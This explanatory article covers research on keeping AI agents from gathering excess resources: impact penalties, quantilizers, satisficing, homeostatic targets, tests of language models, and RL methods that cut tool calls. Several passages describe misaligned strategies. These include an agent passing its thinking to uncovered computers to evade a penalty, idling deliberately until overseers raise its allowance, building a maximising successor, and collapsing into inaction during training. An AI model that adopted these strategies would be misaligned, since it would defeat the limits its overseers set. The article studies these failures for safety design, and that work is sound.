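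Thorstad's detailed criticism concerns a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and he leaves Benson-Tilsen and Soares to a longer version of the paper. Turner and colleagues considered all the ways of swapping an agent's rewards between outcomes, and proved that keeping options open tends to be best in most of them. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has. A man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean he helps her by luck.

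That reply doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof, which doesn't rely on counting possible goals. The bank example is more relevant, because their third result doesn't cover an agent that cares enough about the region it would strip of resources. The dispute is then about how much AI systems will care about such regions, which a theorem can't settle.

A designer who only wants to prevent waste needs only the weaker claim that agents sometimes gather more than their task justifies. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks systems trained on much broader data are less likely to make this kind of mistake.

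### Stopping at good enough

In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested agents that satisfice, which here means carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. Clark recommended a similar approach to the trustees of an ever-growing fund.

A satisficer has less reason to gather resources without limit, but it can still hoard or waste them. If the threshold in the opening example, with 10 units and five tasks, is a total value of 10, the agent could do B, which uses 5 units, and leave the other 5 idle, although A is worth 12 and needs only 4. Or it could do C, D and E, which together are also worth 10 but use 9 units. Both plans meet the threshold, so the threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

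A designer could tell the agent to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. The agent would then do only A, which avoids waste but leaves 6 units unused.

Another version gives the agent 1 point if it makes at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and has it maximise its expected score. After counting 100 paperclips, the agent may still think there is a 1% chance that it miscounted. A second camera might reduce that to 0.1%, and a third might reduce it further. Because the agent can always raise its expected score slightly by becoming more certain, it may keep gathering resources to check its work.

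With a threshold of 95% certainty, the agent wouldn't need the extra cameras, but it could still add them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could also satisfice by building a powerful second agent that maximises, since doing so would meet almost any threshold.

### Drawing from ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts with the actions an ordinary agent might take and the probability of each. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random, weighted by those probabilities. At q = 1 it behaves like the ordinary agent, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like a maximiser restricted to the actions an ordinary agent might take.

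A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is for the ordinary agent. Suppose one office manager in 10,000 would bankrupt the firm with a purchase that scores highest on paper. A quantilizer with q = 10% would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that purchase, whereas a maximiser using the same figures would make it every time.

A quantilizer also reproduces common human habits. If 95% of office managers leave their budget untouched until March, a quantilizer based on their behaviour with q = 10% will do the same at least half the time, because the other 5% can make up at most half of the top-ranked tenth from which it chooses.

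Small risks also add up over many actions. A commenter discussing *Laziness in AI*, an online post about making AI systems less industrious, imagines a bomb that takes ten steps to build. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being the next step, the agent will finish the bomb after 10,000 actions on average. The commenter also doubts that such an agent could do anything very complex or clever. Lowering q makes the agent more capable but weakens the guarantee.

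### Charging for changes in ability

An impact penalty charges an agent for its side effects. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, measures them by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The score for an action a is

R(a) − [1/(N × I)] × Σ wᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

R(a) is the reward for the task itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at some other goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) is how well it could do after doing nothing, the inaction baseline. The weights wᵢ give simpler goals more influence. I is the impact of a reference action that uses a tiny amount of resources, and N is an allowance that the designer sets. In a plan with several steps, the penalty applies at each step.

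The penalty uses the absolute value of the change in the agent's ability to achieve various goals, so it applies to gains as well as losses. It penalises buying machines, which would help with many goals, and burning down a warehouse, which would make some goals harder to achieve. Inaction carries no penalty, a flaw this scheme shares with one-sided moral accounting, although here the agent does earn a reward for its task.

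Suppose a delivery agent has these options:

| Plan | Task reward | Change in ability | Best when N × I is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 0.033 |
| Deliver with its own van | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.033 to 0.6 |
| Buy a fleet first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 7 |
| Take control of the roads | 1 | 0.9 | Above 7 |

Turner proved that the agent never chooses a plan whose impact exceeds N × I. Such a plan would incur a penalty above 1, which is more than the task's maximum reward, so doing nothing would score higher. But the guarantee depends on how well impact is measured. If the measure covers only the next week and the agent can plan a month ahead, it may find actions that affect its ability only after that week, when the effects are no longer counted.

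An early critic of the proposal worried that the right allowance could change during a task. A car with an allowance suited to a narrow tunnel might shut down when it reached an intersection, where its choices have larger effects. Turner answered that the agent would probably build a self-driving car that it could start with one action, provided that starting it had a low impact, rather than drive through the tunnel itself. This avoids the shutdown, but preventing harm from whatever the agent builds then depends on the penalty accounting for that harm.

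The critic also thought that an agent just past the tipping point would gather as much money as it could. This does happen if reward and penalty both rise in proportion to the money, and it is the same all-or-nothing behaviour that a fixed price can produce. Turner replied that the reward has an upper limit, so gathering more money eventually stops being worth the penalty.

### Raising the allowance

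Nobody knows the right N in advance, so the designer can start with a tiny value and raise it until the agent does something useful. In the delivery example, the agent would start using its van long before it had any reason to buy a fleet.

The critic objected that a misaligned agent might do nothing until the allowance was far too large. If humans will raise N while the agent does nothing, inaction seems to lead to a large gain in power. The penalty compares each action with inaction, so the agent would act only when it expected a similarly large gain from an action, and by then the allowance might permit something disastrous.

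Turner gave three answers. The agent judges future plans by its present allowance, N, so the prospect of a bigger allowance doesn't lower their penalty. A bigger allowance also doesn't count as a gain in power, because the penalty measures the agent's ability to achieve ordinary goals, which don't involve an allowance. And an agent with a different N is in effect pursuing a different objective, which the present agent has no reason to serve.

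These answers seem right for an agent that maximises the formula. They are less reassuring if training has produced an agent with some other goal, because that agent could see that staying idle will get it more freedom later. The critic suggested a safer procedure of testing an agent on some tasks, switching it off and starting over with a new one. This weakens the incentive to wait if each new agent has no stake in the previous agent's plans.

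### Penalising a pure gatherer

Another suggestion is to work out what an agent would do if it cared only about gathering resources, and penalise the real agent for doing well by that standard.

Suppose an agent's utility is Xv, where v is a quantity it can influence and X is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent will learn X tomorrow. Raising v by 1 today is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 on average, so it has no reason to change v today. But if each unit of a resource will let it move v by 1 in either direction tomorrow, holding ten units is worth 10 whatever X turns out to be, so today the agent should only gather resources.

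If U is the real agent's success at its task and G is how well it would be doing as a pure gatherer, its score becomes

U − βG,

where β sets the size of the penalty. This discourages hoarding, but it can also reward waste. An agent that finishes its task with ten units left could raise its score by burning them, because a pure gatherer with nothing left does badly. The designer could avoid this by charging only for increases in G above the inaction baseline.

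G is also hard to define. If a committee is going to set v, the gatherer would most want to chair it, but that position is not a general-purpose resource. Averaging over many possible goals would help, but the designer would have to decide how likely each one is, and that choice would affect which actions are penalised. The idea's author said it needed more work, and one commenter doubted that it was workable.

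### Charging for thought

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers AI systems whose goals include a penalty for thinking. This is possible because the systems think by running computations on physical chips. The post illustrates the penalty with a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. A player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the one with the highest number.

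If the best ticket so far is worth x, another ticket raises that value by (1 − x)²/2 on average. A player who pays c per ticket should therefore stop buying once x reaches 1 − √(2c).

| Cost per ticket | Stop at | Average number of tickets bought | Average winning ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
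| More than 0.5 | Don't play | 0 | None |

A player searching through tickets still maximises its payoff, but because searching reduces that payoff, it does best to settle for a good-enough ticket. Similarly, an agent penalised for thinking will settle for a good-enough plan and save computing power. If the penalty is too high or the task is too hard, the agent does best to give up, and it may even switch itself off. A designer may also find it hard to penalise thinking without penalising carrying out the plan, so the agent will tend to favour simple plans.

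An agent could evade the charge by passing its thinking to another computer that the charge doesn't cover. The post argues that the charge gives some protection against this, because it still applies to the agent's thinking until the agent delegates some of it. The agent may therefore accept an ordinary plan before it discovers how to evade the charge. But if it has a 1% chance of discovering this at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. A partial escape also reduces the charge for thinking, so searching for a complete escape becomes more worthwhile. The agent could therefore change quite suddenly from mild behaviour to full maximising. According to the post, a straightforward version of the charge is unlikely to work reliably.

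Penalties on tool calls discourage one kind of effort, and *Laziness in AI* proposes penalising effort more broadly. In its example, half of the agent's utility at any time depends on not working too hard in the next hour. The agent can do light work without penalty, but it may never do a job that needs one hard hour, because however long it waits, it will face the same penalty for starting.

### Punishing too little and too much

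The limits so far mostly restrain an agent whose goal still rewards having more. A two-sided target changes the goal, so that more is better only up to a point. If x is the amount of something and x* is the target, the agent's reward is

−(x − x*)².

With a target of 100, the agent scores −100 at both 90 and 110. It gains 19 by going from 90 to 91 but only 1 by going from 99 to 100, so it has less reason to act as it gets closer. Above the target, it has a reason to stop or reverse.

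The idea resembles homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives a learning agent a penalty of this form, equal to half the squared distance between its internal state and a set point. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a similar model in which animals act to reduce the mismatch between their present state and a stable one, for example by eating when hungry. It also covers a variant that counts mismatches in only one direction. If only shortages count, a surplus is not penalised and the agent loses one reason to stop.

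The choice of x affects whether the agent has a reason to waste resources. If x is the number of units an agent holds and the target is 30, an agent with 40 units gains 100 points by burning ten of them. An expiring budget creates the same incentive in September. A target for the result, such as room temperature, doesn't reward the agent for destroying fuel.

A squared penalty can also give an agent a reason to seek certainty again. The average penalty equals the squared distance between the average level and the target, plus the variance of the level. If the target is 20°C, an agent whose room averages exactly that but often strays by a degree can still gain by buying better equipment to keep the temperature steady. A band with no penalty, say from 19°C to 21°C, removes most of that gain.

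### How language models handled such targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep to goals with limits. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. The models saw the full history of each run. The penalty for missing a target was zero inside a narrow band and rose linearly with distance outside it, rather than quadratically.

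Both models mostly succeeded with one target, but did worse when they had to keep two independent levels near 100 while random changes pushed each one up or down. A model could raise a level by consuming more, but if a level was too high, the model had to wait for it to fall. Both models sometimes pushed one level far above its target, often after many steps of sensible behaviour.

In another simulation, the models divided a harvest between two goods with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. Both models tended to put everything into one good. A hint in the instructions about balancing the two goods improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures.

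| Model and task | What went wrong | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Kept raising one level from step 42, though it was already on target | 227 above target |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Consumed ever larger amounts from step 31, up to 325 in a step | 10,978 above target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two goods, no hint | Harvested only one good from step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
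| GPT-4o mini, two goods, with hint | Harvested only one good from step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

In the run that ended 10,978 above target, the other level finished only 3 above its own.

The remaining simulation produced both hoarding and waste. The models harvested a food stock that grew back more slowly when less of it remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then harvested too little. Near the end of one run, GPT-4o mini took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, and the stock returned to its maximum of 20 every time. The model could have taken 4 at every step without reducing the stock.

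Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures and give no overall failure rates, so the table doesn't show how common the failures are. They also can't tell why the models failed. The models may have copied their own recent actions or fallen back on a habit of maximising. Training may also have favoured adding rewards linearly, which can make it best to pursue one goal and neglect the other. They suggest training models on rewards with diminishing returns or two-sided targets, but didn't test this. Their models received the goals only as instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how a system trained on such targets from the start would behave.

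The failures weaken one of Thorstad's arguments for optimism. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The models in *BioBlue* also seemed to understand their goals at first, yet some later lost sight of them. A good answer to one question is therefore weak evidence of restraint over a long task. But both tested models are small and date from 2024, and the paper's February 2026 revision adds no newer ones, so current models may do much better.

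## Training AI agents to act with fewer tool calls and tokens

The models in *BioBlue* received their limits as instructions and sometimes stopped following them. A developer can instead train an agent to use fewer resources. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent learns to make fewer tool calls only if the score depends on how many it makes.

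In the simplest scheme, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, show why this leads to overuse. Let ΔP be the amount by which a call raises the chance of a correct answer, C the cost of the call and λ the weight that the score gives to cost. The agent should make the call when

ΔP > λC.

Under the basic rule, if the score ignores resource use, λ is zero, and a tool call is worthwhile even if it helps only once in 10,000 calls. The agent is like the insured phone owner who doesn't use a case because someone else pays for the damage.

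Zeng and colleagues observed the effect when they trained Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, to solve maths problems with a tool for running code. They rewarded the models only for correct answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, rounds of tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

They also tested 16 models on school arithmetic. On questions that a model usually solved without tools, it still made an average of 0.93 tool calls per question. Access to tools lowered accuracy on these questions by 3 to 14 points, depending on the type of model. Part of that drop may be a statistical artefact. They used the same unaided scores to pick each model's easy questions and to set the baseline, so lucky answers would inflate the baseline.

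The same models can also use tools too little. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no tool call on questions they solved less than a fifth of the time without tools. Zeng and colleagues think the models treated these questions as already solved when they weren't. Penalizing tool calls would make this problem worse.

### Calls an agent could have skipped

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, measured how many of an agent's tool calls were unnecessary. They collected 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of searching, reading and calculating. Another language model marked each call that the agent could have deleted, or merged with a neighbouring call, without breaking the chain of evidence for its answer. It marked 68% of all calls, and at least one call in 82.8% of the attempts. The rates were similar for the 9B and 27B models.

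The 183 attempts with a removable call had three kinds of fault, and many had more than one.

| Fault | Attempts with this fault | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| A call returns nothing new and useful | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| A call repeats an earlier one | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| The agent ignores a useful clue | 41.5% | 73.7% |

In one attempt, a link to a World Bank table with the needed figures appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it ran out of calls before it could answer.

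The 68% figure probably overstates waste, which was defined at the start by what the agent knew when it chose. A search that finds nothing can be removed in hindsight, but it may have been sensible to try. Repeating a search that has already failed is harder to justify.

### A fixed charge per call

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the score for each call. Suppose success scores 1, each call costs 0.05, and a task needs 12 calls and succeeds half the time. Trying it scores

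0.5 − 12 × 0.05 = −0.1

on average, while making no call and failing scores 0. Training therefore teaches the agent to do nothing. This is collapse to inaction, and it happens even if the principal would gladly pay for 24 calls to get one success.

The danger is greatest early in training, when the agent is still bad at the task. With practice, its success rate might reach 70%, and trying would then score 0.1, but the agent may give up before it gets there. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by separating the two lessons, so that the agent learns to solve tasks before it learns to rely less on tools. Its developers report that the resulting model, Metis, makes far fewer tool calls and is also more accurate.

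Another remedy is to penalize tool calls only in attempts that succeed. In the example, a successful attempt then scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a failed one scores 0, so the average score for trying is 0.2.

| Charge of 0.05 per call | Average score for trying | When guessing without calls scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| On every attempt | −0.1 | Always |
| On correct answers only | 0.2 | If guesses are right more than 20% of the time |
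| None | 0.5 | If guesses are right more than 50% of the time |

Penalizing tool calls and tokens only when the answer is correct restores the agent's incentive to try, but an agent whose guesses are right 30% of the time would still guess rather than use a method that works 50% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind. A correct answer scored 1 minus 0.05 per call, for up to 16 calls, and a wrong one scored −1, so a correct answer with the maximum penalty still scored 0.2. During training, the 7B model averaged 2.77 rounds of calls, compared with 6.83 when it was rewarded only for correctness.

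The paper says the saving doesn't reduce accuracy, which is nearly true. Across three maths tests, the 7B model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average. Most of the loss came from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy fell from 40% to 35.8%, a difference of little more than one of its 30 problems. A 32B model became slightly more accurate while making about 60% fewer calls. Both models had already learned to solve problems with tools before their calls were penalised, which may be why neither collapsed.

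Zeng and colleagues also tried a method without a penalty for tool calls. They trained models on pairs of correct solutions to prefer the one with fewer calls. A 32B model's calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by about 3 points.

### Scoring attempts against one another

A charge can have strange effects because of the way most of these methods turn scores into lessons. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a relative score:

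(score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes attempts with positive relative scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. Here are four correct attempts at one task, with a charge of 0.05 per call:

| Calls | Score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −1.67 |

Training discourages the last attempt even though it found the right answer. Once an agent gets every attempt right, the size of the penalty also has no effect on how strongly training discourages extra calls. A penalty of 0.005 per call would give the same relative scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

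If the agent makes two calls in all four attempts, each attempt scores 0.9 and every relative score is zero. The agent then learns nothing about whether two calls were too many, however large the penalty per call. The relative scores are also zero if it makes no calls and fails in all four attempts. Trying a call is then not rewarded, so an agent that has stopped making calls tends not to start again.

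*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) addresses the problem of correct answers being penalized. It computes separate relative scores for correctness and efficiency, and limits the efficiency score so that it can't outweigh correctness. When every attempt is correct, efficiency can make only a small difference. The method also penalizes tool calls only in correct attempts, and only on tasks that the agent solves more than a fifth of the time.

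In Fang and Sun's tests, a 7B model's tool calls on school arithmetic fell from 0.83 per question to 0.02, while its accuracy rose from 91% to 92.8%. On the harder 2024 AIME, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. The agent therefore cut calls most where it needed tools least. Its accuracy fell by 2.4 points on another competition. Fang and Sun also compared their method with another called OTC, but they allowed their own agent one call per problem and took OTC's results from runs that allowed three, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

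### A yardstick that moves

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025) introduced OTC, which judges how efficiently an attempt uses tools by comparing its number of tool calls with the fewest in any correct attempt from the same group. The abstract reports up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy.

This standard adapts to each task, so nobody has to estimate how many calls the task needs. But it also tightens each time the agent improves. If the best of eight attempts uses three calls, training pushes the agent towards three. If a later attempt happens to succeed with one call, the standard becomes one, and a lucky guess can then lower it to zero. Medicare's spending targets tightened in the same way, but this agent doesn't foresee the next cut and hold back to avoid it.

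Ye and colleagues saw this kind of drift end in collapse when they trained a 27B model with OTC. After 300 training steps, the model made only 0.01 tool calls per attempt. A longer run ended the same way, and the agent's success rate in training also fell. Their 4B and 9B models did not collapse.

The OTC results come from a rival team's reimplementation, which followed the published description because OTC's own code isn't public. The 27B runs used a higher learning rate than the smaller ones. This could partly explain why only the largest model collapsed, but it can't be the whole reason, because Ye and colleagues' own method used the same rate at 27B and did not collapse.

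Tool productivity, a common measure of success, is accuracy divided by average calls, which makes overuse of such charges hard to notice. In the figures that Fang and Sun reproduce for the 2025 AIME, OTC cut a small model's calls from 2.3 to 1.1, and productivity rose by 80% even though accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20%. An agent that was right 5% of the time and made one call per hundred questions would score higher still.

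*Learning When Not to Act*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), keeps the moving yardstick but weakens its pull on hard questions. In each group of 16 attempts, their method, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two. These show whether the agent could have managed without help. If d is the share of attempts that fail and ε is a discount for extra calls, a correct attempt earns

d + (1 − d)ε.

With ε at 0.7, the reward for the attempt is 0.73 on a question the agent usually gets right (d = 0.1) and 0.97 on one it usually gets wrong (d = 0.9). Extra calls therefore lower the reward only slightly when the agent may need them.

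Its developers report about 18% to 25% fewer calls than ordinary GRPO, with better results. For the 7B model, though, calls fell only on questions that required searching for facts, from 2.87 to 2.08. On maths they rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. The trained agent still ran code about once per question on school arithmetic, where the original model had scored 90% without tools.

### How CARE-PO prices a call

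Ye and colleagues set a reference budget, B, for each task before training starts. They take a successful past attempt at the task, and a language model reduces it to the shortest chain of steps that would still support the answer. B is the length of that chain. A second check raises B if the chain is missing steps. In the final set of 300 tasks, the past attempts made 10.5 calls on average, and the budgets ranged from 3 to 5.

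The cost of an attempt, measured in reference budgets, is

u = (calls + repeated calls)/B + (1 − E),

where E is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found. A repeated call therefore counts twice, and an agent that finds half the evidence pays an extra half a budget. The score is

[c + (1 − c)bE] × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))].

The first bracket is the value delivered, which equals 1 if the attempt succeeds (c = 1) and a small credit for evidence found if it fails (c = 0). The second bracket is the efficiency factor, which falls as cost rises, and γ sets how steeply. The factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 because tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

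With a reference budget of 4, b = 0.2 and γ = 1, the scores are:

| Attempt | Cost u | Efficiency factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 4 calls including 2 repeats, all evidence | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Correct, 20 calls, all evidence | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct guess, no calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
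| Wrong, 4 calls, half the evidence | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score multiplies efficiency by success, so an agent can't make up for failure by saving calls. The worst success scores 0.5, and b is small enough to keep every failure below that. A lucky guess gets no bonus for the calls it saved, because the penalty for missing evidence cancels the saving.

The task from earlier needs 12 calls and succeeds half the time. With a reference budget of 12, an agent that attempts it scores at least 0.5 on average. An agent that guesses without making any calls scores, on average, the fraction of its guesses that are right, so it has no reason to guess unless it would be right about half the time too. A wrong budget would make the penalty for calls too large or too small, but the agent would still score higher for reaching the same result with fewer calls.

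The last part of the method deals with groups in which all the attempts are alike. It adds a ninth member to each group of eight attempts, the successful past attempt from which the budget came. If all eight make no call and fail, they score 0 and the ninth scores more, so the eight get relative scores of about −0.35 and the ninth gets 2.83. Training then pushes the agent away from doing nothing and towards what worked in the past attempt. Usually, the past attempt is wordy and scores below average. In that case, the method sets its relative score to zero so that the agent isn't taught to avoid it.

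A user can also choose how much effort the trained agent makes. During training, some prompts carry a low-effort tag and others a high-effort tag. Near the reference budget, the penalty for each call is 2.25 times as large under the low-effort tag. One agent learns both penalty levels, so there is no need to train a separate agent for each.

### What CARE-PO saved

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 165 GAIA questions, with three runs for each agent:

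| Model and training | Success rate | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| 4B, OTC | 28.1% | 4.14 |
| 4B, CARE-PO, low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| 4B, CARE-PO, high effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9B, original | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9B, OTC | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| 9B, CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9B, CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27B, original | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| 27B, OTC, before its collapse | 52.1% | 5.57 |
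| 27B, CARE-PO, low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27B, CARE-PO, high effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

In five of the six CARE-PO rows, the agent succeeds more often and makes fewer calls than the original model. In the sixth, the 9B agent at low effort, success is about the same with 58.6% fewer calls. Compared with low effort, high effort raises the success rate at 9B, lowers it at 27B, and gives no gain at 4B.

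Stating a call budget in the prompt, without additional training, lowered the original 9B model's success rate from 40.2% to 35.4% and slightly increased its number of tool calls.

More than half of the 9B agent's saving at low effort came from attempts that had previously used all 20 permitted calls and almost always ended in wrong answers. A charge on correct answers alone does not penalize that waste. But a language model that reviewed the calls judged that 21% of those the agent cut had been necessary.

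The 9B agent lost accuracy at both effort settings on four other sets of questions, most of which needed only two facts. On one of them, 2Wiki, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. It had learned to economise on long tasks, and at low effort it made less than a quarter of its former calls even on short tasks that needed most of them. The 27B agent showed no significant change in accuracy, and the 4B agent showed no significant loss and some gains at high effort. OTC cut too many calls at 4B, where its accuracy on 2Wiki fell from 66% to 52%.

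CARE-PO never collapsed, and by the end of training at most 2.2% of attempts at any model size made no call. The reason is less clear, because Ye and colleagues did not test the method without the added past attempt, and they removed the penalty for missing evidence only at 9B, where OTC didn't collapse either. Removing that penalty left success unchanged and raised the average number of calls from 3.42 to 4.00, with the entire increase in failed attempts.

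The method's developers produced all of these results, which cover only one family of models and tasks whose answers a program can check. The method also needs a successful past attempt for every training task, so it can't yet be used to train agents to use fewer resources on problems that no agent has solved.

### Bonuses for making calls

Some developers have worried more about underuse of tools and penalized that instead. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a reward penalty of 0.1 if the agent's first turn contains no tool call. This discourages the agent from giving up tools altogether, but it also penalizes the agent when it could have answered at once without them.

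Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, give an agent a bonus for running code in attempts that reach the correct answer. The bonus grows with the number of calls, up to a cap. They describe it as an incentive for efficient use, but an agent that can solve a problem with two calls gets a larger bonus by making a third. The bonus makes more sense for the problems they designed it for, which took about 27 calls each in training. Their 30B agent solved 90.6% of the 2024 AIME.

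A falling number of calls can be hard to interpret without such a bonus. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), an agent that could use tools to examine images started at about 0.63 calls per question and settled at 0.10 to 0.12 after 250 to 300 steps of training. Its developers regard this as learned efficiency, but it could also be the start of a collapse. A better test than counting calls is to force the agent to use its tools on questions where it chose not to, and see whether its answers improve.

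### Token budgets and length penalties

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually pay by the token. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Penalizing only tool calls could therefore shift spending from calls to tokens, if the agent replaces a cheap search with pages of reasoning.

That didn't happen with CARE-PO. At low effort, the 9B agent wrote 45% fewer tokens than the original model and read 67% fewer. The saving in tokens read is larger because each call's result stays in the agent's working text, or context, and the model reads it again at every later step, even if the call achieved nothing.

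Other developers price the tokens directly. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck put a target length in the prompt and score an answer as

correctness − α × |target − tokens used|,

where correctness is 1 or 0. This has the same flaw as the two-sided targets of the last section. If α is 0.0003, the target is 1,000 tokens and the agent solves the problem in 400, it loses 0.18 and can win it back by writing 600 tokens of padding. The formula suits a user who wants a predictable length. For a user who wants to save money, they offer a second version that treats the target as a maximum and multiplies correctness by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer. They report that a 1.5B model trained their way did better than GPT-4o, a much larger model, when both reasoned at the same length.

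The 2025 technical report on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a length penalty based on comparing several attempts at the same problem. The shortest correct attempt gains up to 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5, while wrong answers can lose points for length but never gain any for brevity. If all the attempts are the same length, the penalty is zero. The penalty could slow learning at first, so the developers trained without it and added it later, much as Metis learns to solve tasks before it learns to economise.

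Longer reasoning can save resources or waste them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares agents that reason at length before each tool call with agents that reason briefly and call often. The more deliberate agents made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded, and performed better overall. But *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron and colleagues, 2025) describes software agents that reason at length when they should be running code and reading the result. Generating several solutions and choosing the one with the least overthinking raised performance by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%. Agents can substitute reasoning for tool calls and vice versa, so a designer who penalizes only one should expect the agent to use more of the other.

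Cutting tokens can also cause extra calls. When an agent's context gets too long, software may shorten it by deleting parts of earlier tool results. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an agent that answers business questions for an e-commerce company. If the software deleted something the agent later needed, the agent called the tool again. Under several fixed rules for cutting the context, the agent used 3% to 24% more tokens than when everything was kept.

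The developers trained a separate program to decide how much of each result to keep, with a penalty for calls that the agent had to repeat. On 40 new questions, this cut total tokens by 29% to 46%, and success rates were about the same or higher. They ran the test themselves on a private system, so others would find it hard to check.

### When to stop gathering information

A designer who can't retrain the agent can add a separate rule that decides when it has enough information. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, start from a ranked list of tools that might help with a task and ask how far down the list the agent should go. For a single step, they show that it should take the next tool when

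(value with the tool − value without it)/cost of the tool ≥ λ,

which is the basic rule applied to information.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Suppose a customer's refund requires both an order record and a payment record, each tool call costs 0.12, and completing the task is worth 1. The first record alone is worth nothing, so the agent stops before retrieving either, even though retrieving both would gain it 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Feng and colleagues therefore propose a rule that compares stopping now with the best later stopping point.

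The rule for when to stop adding tools is trained to give the most weight to the mistakes with the largest losses. Stopping before the first record loses 0.76, while taking an unnecessary third tool loses only 0.12, so an agent in doubt should usually take the extra tool. In a live test with simulated shop customers, the rule gave the agent an average of 4.4 information tools per task instead of 7, or 37% fewer, with similar success. These figures count the tools made available, and the number of calls may differ. When tool costs were fairly low, a simple threshold on each tool's relevance per unit of cost did about as well.

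The rule fixes the choice before any tool runs, so the choice can't depend on what the first tool finds. An older rule from economics does take earlier findings into account. It comes from a 1979 model by Martin Weitzman, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. The searcher stops once the expected improvement on the best prize so far is no larger than the cost of opening the box, for every box still closed. The ticket machine in the last section is a simple case. Weitzman's searcher keeps only one prize, though, and an AI agent often needs to combine several findings.

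Deciding what to do at every step also uses resources. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built a controller that prompts the language model before each step to estimate the step's likely gain and the model's uncertainty. The controller then subtracts penalties for cost, uncertainty and repetition, and takes the step with the highest score. They compared it on 200 questions with ReAct, a standard loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it produces an answer.

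| Method | Answer quality (F1, from 0 to 1) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 |
| Controller | 0.236 | 1,294 |
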